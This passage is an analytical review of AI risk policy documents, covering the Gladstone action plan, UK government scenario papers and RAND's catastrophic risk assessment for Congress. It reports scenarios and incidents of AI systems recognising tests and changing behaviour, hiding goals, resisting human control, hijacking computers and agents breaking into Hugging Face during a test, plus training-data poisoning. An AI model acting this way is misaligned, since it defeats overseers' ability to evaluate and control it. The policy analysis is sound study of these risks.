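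In TIME's slightly different account of the example, the ceiling might lie just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini. Since outsiders could only estimate these figures, the accounts may differ only on whether existing models would fall just inside or just outside the limit. Either ceiling would have stopped developers from training a larger next generation. Jeremie Harris sounded less drastic in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, where he criticized people who "argue for an unrealistic full stop on AI progress". The plan allows progress to resume once developers can show that their models are safe, but in 2024 nobody knew how long that would take.

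### The dispute over publishing weights

The Gladstone report also proposed that the government urgently consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models* pointed out that such a ban would affect Meta, which published its Llama models.

Edouard Harris told TIME that he and his co-authors had spent a long time looking for alternatives. They settled on a ban because safeguards are cheap to remove and publication is irreversible. He acknowledged to VentureBeat that open models help safety research, and said he wanted more open releases eventually, once people had learned to measure how dangerous someone else could make a model, which he said no one yet knew how to do.

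Stability AI argued in its filing that open models promote transparency and competition. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that policies that concentrate an industry in fewer companies can weaken the Pentagon's supply chain. It treats the argument over open models as a test case.

Gregory Allen, who directed an AI centre at the same think tank, raised the strongest practical objection. He agreed that open models made the risks harder for policymakers to handle, but told TIME that US law has limited reach and asked whether the open-source community would move to Europe.

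In *Policy Approaches*, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, also considered whether to restrict the wide availability of model weights. It noted that supporters believed restrictions could make biological weapons harder to develop and stop rival countries from building on American models. In a report that CSIS quotes, the Biden administration nevertheless decided that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights for the time being.

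Developers soon went past the example threshold. In July 2024, less than five months after Gladstone published the plan, Meta and the French company Mistral released open models in the same class as GPT-4. Strange Loop Canon's *LLMs breach a threshold* treated the releases as another reason not to regulate by FLOP. The lack of any known catastrophe from them suggests that Zvi was right to think the example too strict for models of that size. It is much weaker evidence about the more capable open models that came later, and the risk from the 2024 models also depends on what people later learn to do with them.

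Allen's point about jurisdiction also looks stronger with hindsight. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by the research organization Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The Chinese company DeepSeek then narrowed the gap with its open R1 model, which came close to the leading closed models. A US ban could not have covered that release. It might have slowed DeepSeek if the company had relied on American open models, but it would also have left users around the world with fewer alternatives to Chinese ones.

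### Reception and the State Department's response

Reactions to the report as a whole were mixed. David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that he saw "a lot of hype" but also many real threats. Readers who already worried about AI risk were more favorable. *AI Safety Action Plan*, a forum post from the day the report was published, praised the plan as detailed and concrete, though the poster had read the executive summary and only skimmed the rest.

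Allen considered the proposed training ban "extremely unlikely to be adopted" unless an outside shock changed the government's approach. He was responding to a summary from TIME, but his reason did not depend on the details. US policy at the time used compute thresholds to decide which developers had to report to the government, and a ban would have been a different kind of rule. So far he has been right. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* describes how the administration had moved by 2026 from opposing all AI regulation to a voluntary review of the most advanced models, but that is still far from a legal limit on training.

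The State Department did not answer TIME's questions, but an official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report as part of its constant assessment of how AI fits its goal of protecting US interests. The official stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. The official's comments do not show whether the bureau that ordered the report added AI to the risks it monitors.

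Gladstone may have had more influence through its briefings. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credited the company with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT. His praise appears in Gladstone's own press release, so it is not independent evidence, but he was in a position to know whether the briefings took place.

### Gladstone's later work

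Mark Beall left the company before the plan came out and started Americans for AI Safety, a political action committee. TIME reported that the committee hoped to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. The committee did not disclose how much money donors had promised.

In June 2024 Gladstone AI published a guide for Congress based on the action plan. It proposed a tiered licensing system for model developers, hardware suppliers and data centre operators, together with liability rules and legal protection for whistleblowers. Developers would have to demonstrate "with high confidence" that a model was safe and secure before developing it. The company's announcement of the guide does not mention a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute.

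This could be as strict as a ban, though it sounds milder. The survey had argued that developers can neither predict a larger model's abilities nor rule out dangerous ones. If so, no developer could honestly give the required assurance about a new frontier model, and a regulator who applied the rule literally would have to refuse every licence. The guide's approach does avoid one weakness of a compute limit, because developers would still have to show that a model was safe even if better algorithms let them train it with less compute.

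When it announced the guide, Gladstone said it was a for-profit company that got most of its revenue from government and deliberately took no money from venture capitalists or donors. This makes it less dependent on the AI industry and on campaigning philanthropists, but no less dependent on the government remaining concerned about AI. Gladstone also sold its own AI products, and said it was the first company to deliver a GPT-4-powered application to the US Air Force. In 2025 the Harris brothers published another report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, about the security that a national effort to build superintelligence would need.

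## Expert workshops and scenarios: the United Kingdom's 2023 papers

Gladstone AI interviewed insiders about the dangers of AI and recommended responses to the US government. While those interviews were under way, UK officials were consulting experts so that delegates to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, would share an understanding of the risks. The UK papers contain few policy proposals. They mostly describe the experts' many disagreements, including over when AGI might arrive, with views ranging from 2025 to never.

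### The documents and who wrote them

The government published three documents on 25 October 2023, none of them a statement of policy. DSIT wrote the main discussion paper. The original version, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), stated its conclusion in its subtitle, "the need for further research into AI risk". DSIT acknowledged that it had concentrated on the evidence for risks. The paper's eight outside reviewers, who included Bengio, Narayanan and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commented on the text but did not endorse it.

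The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). Its officials read the research and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Gladstone kept its sources anonymous, but GO-Science published a list of the people it consulted, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Seven of the roughly fifty people on the list worked for Google DeepMind. GO-Science did not identify who held which opinion.

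GO-Science acknowledged that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not examine the models' inner workings. Consulting more people from either group would not have fixed these weaknesses in the evidence.

The third document, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, looks only about two years ahead and draws partly on intelligence assessments. GO-Science credits it in footnotes only to "HMG" (His Majesty's Government). The document has no list of experts, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

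GO-Science summarised five scenarios for 2030 in its October paper and promised a fuller account "shortly". That fourth document, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024, but the public could not read it until DSIT added it to the collection on 28 April 2025. GO-Science warned in it that parts might soon be out of date.

### How GO-Science built its scenarios

A scenario here is a story about how the world might reach a particular state by 2030. GO-Science wanted officials to be able to test a policy against several of them.

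GO-Science first used desk research and expert workshops to identify 27 factors that were important to the future of AI and hard to predict. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, it described two extreme outcomes. On capability, the lower extreme was gradual improvement in systems that respond to a person's request, and the upper was an early AGI that could improve itself and set its own goals.

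Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5 = 32 possible worlds, too many to be useful. GO-Science therefore used a form of morphological analysis, comparing the outcomes in pairs to find combinations that made no sense. The ten outcomes form 40 pairs, excluding the five pairs of opposites. If experts decided, for example, that weak AI could not come into heavy use, that would eliminate eight worlds, because the other three uncertainties can still turn out in 2^3 = 8 ways. The analysis left 13 worlds.

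Experts then voted to help choose the final five scenarios, and GO-Science wrote a narrative for each. The aim was a diverse and interesting set that would challenge policymakers' thinking. A scenario's inclusion therefore shows that experts found it plausible and useful, but not that they thought it likely.

GO-Science also deliberately left any new UK government action out of its scenarios, so that officials could add their own policies and see what difference they made. It left out largely benign futures too, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require such action.

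### Five versions of 2030

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five uncertainties. "Access" means how open AI is to people outside a few large companies.

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
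| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, open-source developers combine existing systems into autonomous agents in the late 2020s. The agents devise their own sub-goals and pursue them regardless of collateral damage, for example by hijacking other people's computers. By 2030, intelligence services are becoming aware of terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with these tools.

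In the scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a few technology companies control capable but fairly narrow systems, which do what their operators expect. The harm comes from unemployment and poverty, and the public turns against the technology. In the "Wild West" scenario, many companies and countries offer moderately capable systems, and the authorities cannot keep up with fraud, voice cloning and political interference.

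Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge comes closest to depicting loss of control. A large company launches what it calls an AGI, and the system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it recognised the tests and changed its behaviour. It may also be able to improve its own code. Some researchers fear that this could lead to an uncontrollable superintelligence, but the scenario ends before anyone learns whether they are right.

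In the AI Disappoints scenario, systems still make factual errors and struggle with multi-step tasks. Investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing, and most people are indifferent to AI.

The Knife's Edge scenario scores 4 out of 5 for safety, even though its evaluators have little confidence that they could detect deception. The score seems to reflect the safety work that developers have done, which may be quite different from how safe the system is. No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, so officials could not use the set to see what a close international agreement would achieve.

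### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

GO-Science says that its 2023 scenarios are not predictions. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the GO-Science set that replaced them, treats estimates of likelihood as out of scope. It explains that scenarios are for situations in which people do not know even the range of possible outcomes and more data or calculation would not settle the question.

The five scenarios overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all of them, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new before 2030, which GO-Science calls implausible. A detailed scenario is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. For example, if five independent uncertainties each had two equally likely outcomes, any particular combination would have a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3 percent.

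These are good reasons not to attach a number to each scenario. Without numbers, though, a department that can take only one precaution cannot tell which future to prepare for first, even if it can work out from the scenarios which futures each precaution would help in.

### Two routes to loss of control

The scenarios show what a world with poorly controlled AI might look like. DSIT's discussion paper explains two ways people might lose that control, which correspond to passive and active loss of control.

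On the passive route, organizations hand over decisions to AI because it is cheaper or more effective than people. DSIT said they might struggle to take those decisions back because, as production comes to depend on AI, restoring human control becomes more expensive and removing a system that nobody fully understands becomes risky. Many people might notice the problem and still be unable to stop it, as with climate change.

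DSIT's examples are recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed American patients. They support the beginning of the argument by showing that organizations will keep using systems with known faults. Their support for the end is much weaker, because these are mostly narrow systems, a category DSIT otherwise excluded from its paper, and their owners could still switch them off.

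The active route requires a system that is disposed to reduce human control and capable of doing so despite people's countermeasures. The disposition might come from a person, such as a terrorist who instructs a system to preserve itself. It might also come from an unintended goal that the system could pursue more easily with less human interference, which is Gladstone's argument about power-seeking. DSIT noted that some researchers regarded this as the default outcome of current AI development, while others doubted that anyone could judge such a hypothetical scenario.

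DSIT looked for early signs that AI systems could manipulate people, hack, and survive and spread on computer networks. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one side. They were considerably more likely to agree with that side in a later survey. The model influenced their opinions, but persuading an engineer to disable a safeguard would take far more influence. DSIT found that no system in 2023 could replicate and adapt on its own, although AI agents could perform some of the necessary tasks.

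The two routes can reinforce each other. For instance, a system that already manages a company's payments can move money without hacking anything.

### "Highly unlikely", but not ruled out

GO-Science defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. For AI to pose such a risk, it wrote, a model would first have to gain, or receive from people, some control over systems with significant impacts, such as weapons or financial systems. The model would then have to manipulate those systems while making people's countermeasures ineffective.

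GO-Science described three ways in which this might happen. A misaligned system might pursue a goal that harms people and avoid correction. One company might gain such a lead that its model underlies many critical systems, which then fail together. Or people might come to depend irreversibly on systems they do not understand. According to the executive summary, a system would also have to be able to avoid being switched off, but this condition fits only the first scenario. A country that depends on AI to run its hospitals or power stations may be able to switch the AI off, but not without shutting down those services.

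The summary also states that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, and that many experts considered one highly unlikely. Both can be true, because the first statement describes the evidence and the second describes people's opinions. An expert who puts the chance at 1 percent thinks the threat is very unlikely but has not ruled it out. To rule it out, she would have to show that at least one of the necessary conditions could never be met, for example because people will always be able to shut a system down. Nobody could show this in 2023, since GO-Science found that experts disagreed about whether developers could build reliable shutdown systems.

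Both statements can therefore be true, but the first is weak, because governments spend nothing on many dangers that nobody can rule out. This danger deserves attention because the possible harm is so large. For illustration, a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. GO-Science did not report what probability its experts would have given.

The paper's wording makes it harder to guess what probability is meant. The paper reproduces the British yardstick for expressing probability in words, on which "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent. Experts who dismissed the idea of human extinction from AI presumably put its probability below 10 percent. Elsewhere GO-Science wrote "very low likelihood", which suggests the yardstick's lowest category, a "remote chance" of up to 5 percent.

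### Too speculative or too mild?

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak presented the papers as a matter of "being honest with people about the risks", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Trade publications focused on more immediate dangers. Decision Marketing's *Govt paints grim picture of future as AI Summit looms* led with cyberattacks, fraud and loss of trust in online content. The headline of CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* also said that the government would not "rush to regulate".

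Critics of the wider debate thought that talk of extinction distracted from harms already happening. GO-Science recorded this objection and cited an essay by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who had urged people to focus on real harm instead of "End-of-Humanity Hype". The objection applies somewhat to GO-Science's paper, which left most present-day harms to other publications, but less to DSIT's discussion paper, which covered misinformation, jobs and bias before loss of control.

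GO-Science tried to reconcile concerns about present and future risks by arguing that work on today's risks would help prepare for some future ones. It added that neglecting clear near-term risks in favour of unpredictable ones would be inefficient. The first argument works for fraud or cyberattacks, where the future problem is a larger version of the present one. It works less well for a system that evades shutdown, because reducing bias in a hiring tool teaches developers little about how to stop such a system.

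One can also argue that the papers were too mild. In March 2023 a large group of researchers and entrepreneurs had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Anyone who agreed with them would find a call for further research inadequate. DSIT also described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits, which is a strange choice for a paper that also covers a permanent and catastrophic loss of human control.

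The summit held a separate roundtable on loss of control, alongside sessions on misuse, unpredictable advances in capability and the integration of AI into society. DSIT had called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", but the organizers gave it the same standing as dangers that were already visible.

### The forecasts to 2025

The intelligence-based assessment is the easiest of the papers to check because it combines dates with terms from the yardstick. Its deadline is slightly unclear because the UK government's analysts wrote "by 2025" in some places and "over the next 18 months" in others. The second phrase points to spring 2025. The table uses the end of 2025, which is a harder test for a forecast that something will not happen.

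| Possible development | Analysts' judgement | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress slows | Unlikely (25–35%) | It did not slow |
| Developers release larger, better language models | Almost certain (95–100%) | They did |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | They came closer but did not overtake them |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | The known uses described below fell short of this |

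GO-Science cites measurements of AI progress by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take people. The length of tasks that the best models could complete about half the time rose from about four minutes to 12 hours by February 2026. The analysts had been unsure whether better models would lead to much better practical applications by 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, so many people evidently found it useful.

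The hacking forecast came closer to being wrong. Professional Security's *AI safety report* quotes a speaker who described state-sponsored hackers using AI to write malicious code and find weaknesses, which is the kind of help for human attackers that the analysts had expected. But in the summer of 2026, little more than half a year after the deadline, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

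All four developments turned out as the analysts thought more likely, which is a good record but a very short one. If the middle of each range was the correct probability and the forecasts were independent, the chance of this result was 0.7 × 0.975 × 0.85 × 0.7, or about 41 percent, so at least one wrong forecast was more likely than not.

Other forecasts are harder to score. The analysts thought it highly likely that criminals' use of AI would make fraud more frequent and more sophisticated. The same speaker in Professional Security described thieves who impersonated officials on a live video call and stole $25 million. The case shows that such fraud is possible and lucrative, but a single theft can't establish a trend. The analysts also wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 and that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge, but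 both statements would have been hard to disprove.

On weapons, the analysts expected generative AI to help violent groups gather knowledge, but thought the need for physical supplies would almost certainly continue to hinder sophisticated attacks. DSIT added that no study had yet compared frontier AI with an ordinary web search, so nobody knew how much more it helped. By 2026 GO-Science was more worried and wrote that AI systems had crossed "critical thresholds" for severe misuse in 2025. Its source was an Anthropic press release, which is evidence that a developer was concerned, not that anyone had built a weapon.

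The assessment contains no forecast about loss of control, so its good record does not make the other papers' claims on that subject more credible.

### The scenarios and the AI of 2026

The scenarios describe 2030, so it is too early to make a final judgement about them. GO-Science published a replacement set in June 2026, after working with AISI and DSIT, and comparing the two sets shows how well the 2023 scenarios have held up so far.

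AI Disappoints has proved the least accurate description of the technology. It described systems in 2030 that struggle with complex reasoning and usually need close supervision. By 2026, GO-Science already described agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with minimal human intervention. In Slow Burn, the new scenario with the slowest progress, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Like AI Disappoints, Slow Burn includes investor disappointment, with a market correction in 2028.

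The AI of 2026 combines parts of the other scenarios. A few companies dominate the frontier, as in the Knife's Edge scenario. China leads in open-weight models, which fits the Wild West, where authoritarian states release some of the most advanced systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face resembled those in Unpredictable Advanced AI, which pursue their goals with little regard for collateral damage. In that scenario, open-source developers build the agents in the late 2020s, so officials who had prepared for it as written would have been watching those developers. The real agents came earlier, from one of the largest companies, and escaped during a test.

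For the new set, GO-Science kept the method but added AI's effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty. It also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, in which people stay involved in most tasks and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Open Frontier, capable open models spread and criminals exploit them. In Transformation Economy, generally safe systems displace large numbers of office workers.

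The most extreme scenario changed the most. In GO-Science's 2023 version, Knife's Edge, researchers are unsure whether the AI system is hiding anything, and the scenario leaves the question open. In Take-Off, the AI systems have acquired concealed goals during training, resist human control, can coordinate with one another and have significant control over critical systems.

GO-Science's general conclusion is also firmer. In its 2026 findings, it says that without government intervention, AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". It no longer adds that many experts consider this highly unlikely, but it still gives no probability. Saying that AI "could" cause such harms is little stronger than the 2023 statement that nobody could rule out such a threat, so the change in tone is better evidence that officials have become more concerned than that anyone has measured the risk.

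## Comparing AI with other catastrophes: the assessment Congress ordered in 2022

GO-Science declined to give its scenarios probabilities, but the US Congress had already ordered its own officials to assess how likely various global disasters were and how much harm each would do. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022, required them to compare the risks from new technologies such as AI with those from nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

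### What the Act requires

In the U.S. Code, Congress defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The latter is narrower than the definition GO-Science used in 2023, which also covered societal collapse. Neither of the Act's definitions sets a number of deaths, and its list of example threats mentions "emerging technologies" but does not name AI.

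The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to coordinate the assessment with senior officials across the government, including the Pentagon, the FBI and NASA. The Secretary then had to report to four congressional committees by 23 December 2023, and must report again every ten years. Congress wanted experts' estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It also wanted estimates for each threat, "where reasonably feasible and credible", and a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall significantly within ten years.

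The bill as first introduced in Congress would have made the president responsible for the assessment, with support from a committee co-chaired by a White House representative and an official from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The final Act gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and FEMA.

After the assessment, DHS must add an annex to the federal government's emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, the planners must assume that the catastrophe has disabled or destroyed several levels of critical infrastructure. Within a year of the annex, FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy, and DHS must recommend to Congress how to close gaps in preparedness. The notes to *6 U.S.C. § 824* also call for an after-action report on the exercise.

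The Act sets no date for the annex, and the deadline for the exercise runs from the day DHS adds the annex, so the exercise cannot be overdue unless DHS does so. RAND researchers published their analysis for DHS, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the Secretary's report was due. They called it a foundation for the Act's other requirements, which suggests that the annex and the exercise were still to come. It is unclear whether DHS has completed either since.

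### How RAND compared the hazards

The researchers worked in the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for DHS, and their results do not necessarily reflect the department's views. They took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and dealt with synthetic biology under pandemics. They searched research databases for unclassified studies of each hazard and summarised what they found. Two members of the team covered AI.

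For every hazard, Willis and colleagues asked how it could cause harm, what the consequences would be, whether the risk would change in the next decade, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. They sorted the consequences into four types. Mortality is the number of deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude. Ecosystem instability means damage to the natural systems that people depend on, and societal instability means disruption of economies and governments. Reduced human capability, an idea they took from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, means the loss of things such as bodily health and control over one's environment.

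The researchers included the last three types because a disaster might kill relatively few people and still bring society to a halt. They also considered a threshold from a paper submitted to the United Nations, under which an event is a global catastrophe if it kills more than 10 million people or causes more than $10 trillion in damage. By that standard alone, cardiovascular disease would qualify, since it kills more than 20 million people every year. They kept the threshold as one measure among several.

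Probabilities are not central to the assessment. According to the assessment, the evidence on new or poorly understood risks is too thin for anyone to trust an estimate, even one that experts produced through a careful procedure. It also argues that the six hazards arise from such different processes that ranking them by probability would hide more than it showed.

This is a reasonable scientific position, but it doesn't fully meet Congress's requirements. The Act lets officials omit estimates for individual threats when such estimates aren't feasible or credible. It makes no such exception for the cumulative 30-year estimate. The summary of RAND's findings contains no cumulative estimate, only the finding that the overall risk has been increasing and will probably continue to increase.

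### AI beside the other five

The table condenses RAND's findings.

| Hazard | Most serious consequences | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse; could destabilise institutions and infrastructure or disempower people | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones; possible extinction through ecological damage | Estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80 percent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
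| Pandemics | Mass death and illness, economic and social disruption | No single figure; human behaviour makes them more likely | Strong on natural outbreaks, weak on laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Climate change | Deaths, unstable ecosystems, slower economic growth | Warming of 2°C is likely; more than 4°C has a chance below 1 percent | Good near-term temperature forecasts, uncertain tipping points | Increasing |
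| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation and possible extinction from the largest | An object 3 km across strikes about every 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations | Constant or decreasing |
| Supervolcanoes | Damage to ecosystems, followed by social instability and deaths | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, less clear when, where and with what global effects | Constant |

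RAND gives a supereruption an annual probability of 6.7 × 10^-5. Over the Act's 30-year horizon, the chance of at least one is about 0.2 percent (1 − (1 − 0.000067)^30). For the largest asteroids, the 30-year chance is about 1 in 330,000.

No comparable calculation exists for AI. The RAND team cites a study in which 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. Geologists derive the supervolcano's 0.2 percent from traces of past eruptions, whereas the 5 percent comes from the opinions of a group in which many had a background in studying existential risk. The two numbers therefore don't show that AI is 25 times as dangerous, and the RAND team was right not to present them as the same kind of measurement.

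The assessment was less consistent about opinions on nuclear war. Its summary table gives the range of published estimates, from negligible to above 80 percent, even though nobody can verify those either. The estimates for AI appear only in the chapter itself, so a policymaker who read just the summary would miss them. In surveys, machine learning researchers put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5 percent in 2016, 2 percent in 2019 and 5 percent again in 2022.

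Willis and colleagues use "deeply uncertain" for situations in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model of the world to use, what probabilities to put into it or how to value the outcomes. The term doesn't mean "unlikely", and they warn elsewhere that low confidence in an estimate does not make the probability low.

### "Entropy and chaos"

The AI chapter starts with how AI differs from the other five hazards. Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical effect of its own. It does damage by changing what people and machines do. The chapter compares it to petrol poured on a fire, adding "entropy and chaos" to problems people already struggle with. AI can do this without being superintelligent, and the chapter judges existing and near-future systems capable enough.

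AI could add to a catastrophe by being used as a weapon or by failing after people have put it in charge of something important. The chapter covers much the same alignment problems as the Gladstone report, as well as the risk that an attacker may interfere with the system. Researchers have corrupted models by tampering with 0.1 percent of their training data, and have made a self-driving car's vision system miss a stop sign by putting stickers on the sign.

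The chapter then examines these failures in five areas. On nuclear war, it rates a badly designed system detonating a weapon by itself as the least likely scenario. It expresses more concern about an AI warning system that wrongly reports an incoming strike and leads a president to retaliate. A government might also start a war because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its AI can find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles. AI could raise the risk even if every country kept it out of nuclear command systems, for example by helping a military locate submarines that another country relies on to deter an attack.

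AI might help someone design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but the attacker would still have to make it, which is difficult.

As an example of environmental damage, the AI chapter describes a hypothetical AI system that farmers use to maximise output and that clears forests because nobody told it forests were valuable. The chapter considers AI about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as people are, "which seems high as it is". This is hard to reconcile with the climate chapter's view that even very damaging effects of climate change might not amount to a global catastrophe. The two chapters seem to use different standards for what is catastrophic.

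The evidence about institutions and infrastructure is more concrete. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day. Attackers could cause blackouts by sending people fake discount offers that persuade them to use electricity at peak times. The assessment concluded that whether such disruptions grow into a global catastrophe depends more on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems are than on how advanced the AI is.

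The chapter's examples of over-trust fit what other assessments call passive loss of control. In one, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real, then submitted a brief that included them. The chapter also cites research on automation complacency in aviation and medicine. Its discussion of definitions suggests that civilization could collapse slowly as companies and governments build AI into critical infrastructure.

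The AI chapter's overall judgement is surprisingly mild. RAND found "simply inadequate evidence" that the added chaos would lead to global catastrophic risks within 30 years. Yet the summary table lists the amplification of existing catastrophic risks as AI's most significant consequence. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the strength of the evidence and the second is about how harm would come about, but a hurried reader could take either one as RAND's answer.

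### Can separate hazards capture a shared cause?

If AI mainly acts through other hazards, its contribution is hard to represent in a table with one row per hazard. Suppose AI raises the 30-year chance of nuclear war from 10 to 12 percent and the chance of a severe pandemic from 10 to 13 percent, but never causes a catastrophe by itself. The table would include the extra two and three percentage points under nuclear war and pandemics, and AI's own row would be empty. Adding them to the AI row as well would count the same disasters twice.

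Separate rows also hide the chance that several disasters happen together. If a nuclear war and a pandemic each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of both is 1 percent if they are independent, but it can be as high as 10 percent if both happen only when the same technology goes wrong. A government planning for one disaster can assume that the rest of the world will send help, but that assumption fails when several disasters happen at once.

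Willis and colleagues discuss how hazards interact in their final chapter. A warmer climate can spread disease to new regions, a pandemic can make war more likely, and the shock of a very large asteroid might trigger a supervolcano. They describe AI as both a multiplier of other risks and a possible way to reduce them, since it could help people develop vaccines or track asteroids. This discussion does not change the ratings for the individual hazards.

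A better method would estimate each hazard's risk with and without AI and treat the difference as AI's contribution. This would also account for AI's benefits, since the difference would be negative wherever AI lowers the risk. The RAND team already had the right concept in "net risk", the risk that remains after subtracting a technology's benefits and the effects of precautions. However, this method requires two uncertain estimates for each hazard, and the team already distrusted the one that the old method required. Analysts could at least report whether AI raises or lowers each risk and how confident they are in that judgment.

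The problem has practical consequences for emergency response. For the other hazards, the RAND team lists ways to respond and recover, such as stockpiling food before a nuclear war. For AI it calls response and recovery "not applicable", because nobody knows which form the catastrophe would take. But if AI causes harm by starting a nuclear war or a pandemic, stockpiles and vaccines will help just as much as they would without AI. The Act's own annex is more sensible. Its planners have to prepare for a country without working infrastructure, where people need food and water whatever caused the failure.

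### The verdict on human disempowerment

Human disempowerment is the only pathway in the chapter that does not depend on another hazard. It is the most extreme form of active loss of control, in which a far more capable AI system takes power and resources from people.

RAND called the likelihood over a century unknowable, but found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. It said that even if people lost control of a very capable system, it was unclear how a catastrophe would follow, and it regarded such scenarios as thought exercises.

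The support for the 30-year judgement is thin. Its footnote cites two works. One is about whether AI could be conscious, but a system does not need to be conscious to resist being switched off. The other, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argues that some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score their tests. If so, progress is smoother than it looked, but smooth progress can still produce large advances in 30 years. The chapter also describes existing AI systems as confined to a single cognitive domain, a few paragraphs after explaining that developers can adapt language models to a large variety of tasks.

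RAND's doubt about how a catastrophe would follow from loss of control conflicts with its own framework. The team counts the loss of certain human capabilities as a consequence, and one of these is control over one's environment. If an AI system permanently took that control away from everyone, this would be a global catastrophe under the assessment's definition even if nobody died. The team could still argue that such an event is very unlikely, but it had no reason to ask what further harm the event would have to cause to count as a catastrophe.

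The final chapter is more cautious and says that whether and when AGI might threaten people is a matter of "serious debate". RAND has since taken the subject more seriously. In September 2026 it published a paper on American strategy for superintelligence. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* introduces the paper with the remark that "a growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible". A change in expert opinion is not proof, but it weakens a judgement that rested on the absence of evidence in 2024.

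### Pielke's reading

Two weeks after the assessment appeared, the policy scholar Roger Pielke wrote in *Global Existential Risks* that it was well done and an "excellent starting point". He was most interested in the chapter on climate change, and concluded from it that climate change is important but not an existential risk. He thought worry about it should not distract people from dangers that get less attention.

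Pielke has good support for this in the climate chapter. It considers defining a climate catastrophe as an event that kills a quarter of the population, or about two billion people, and finds no published study that suggests a single event of that size. But this standard is 200 times the threshold of 10 million deaths discussed elsewhere in the assessment. The summary also says that warming above 4°C could have catastrophic outcomes, and the final chapter says that the potential for extinction can't be reliably assessed for any hazard except asteroids and supervolcanoes. Pielke's conclusion is therefore a little firmer than the assessment's own.

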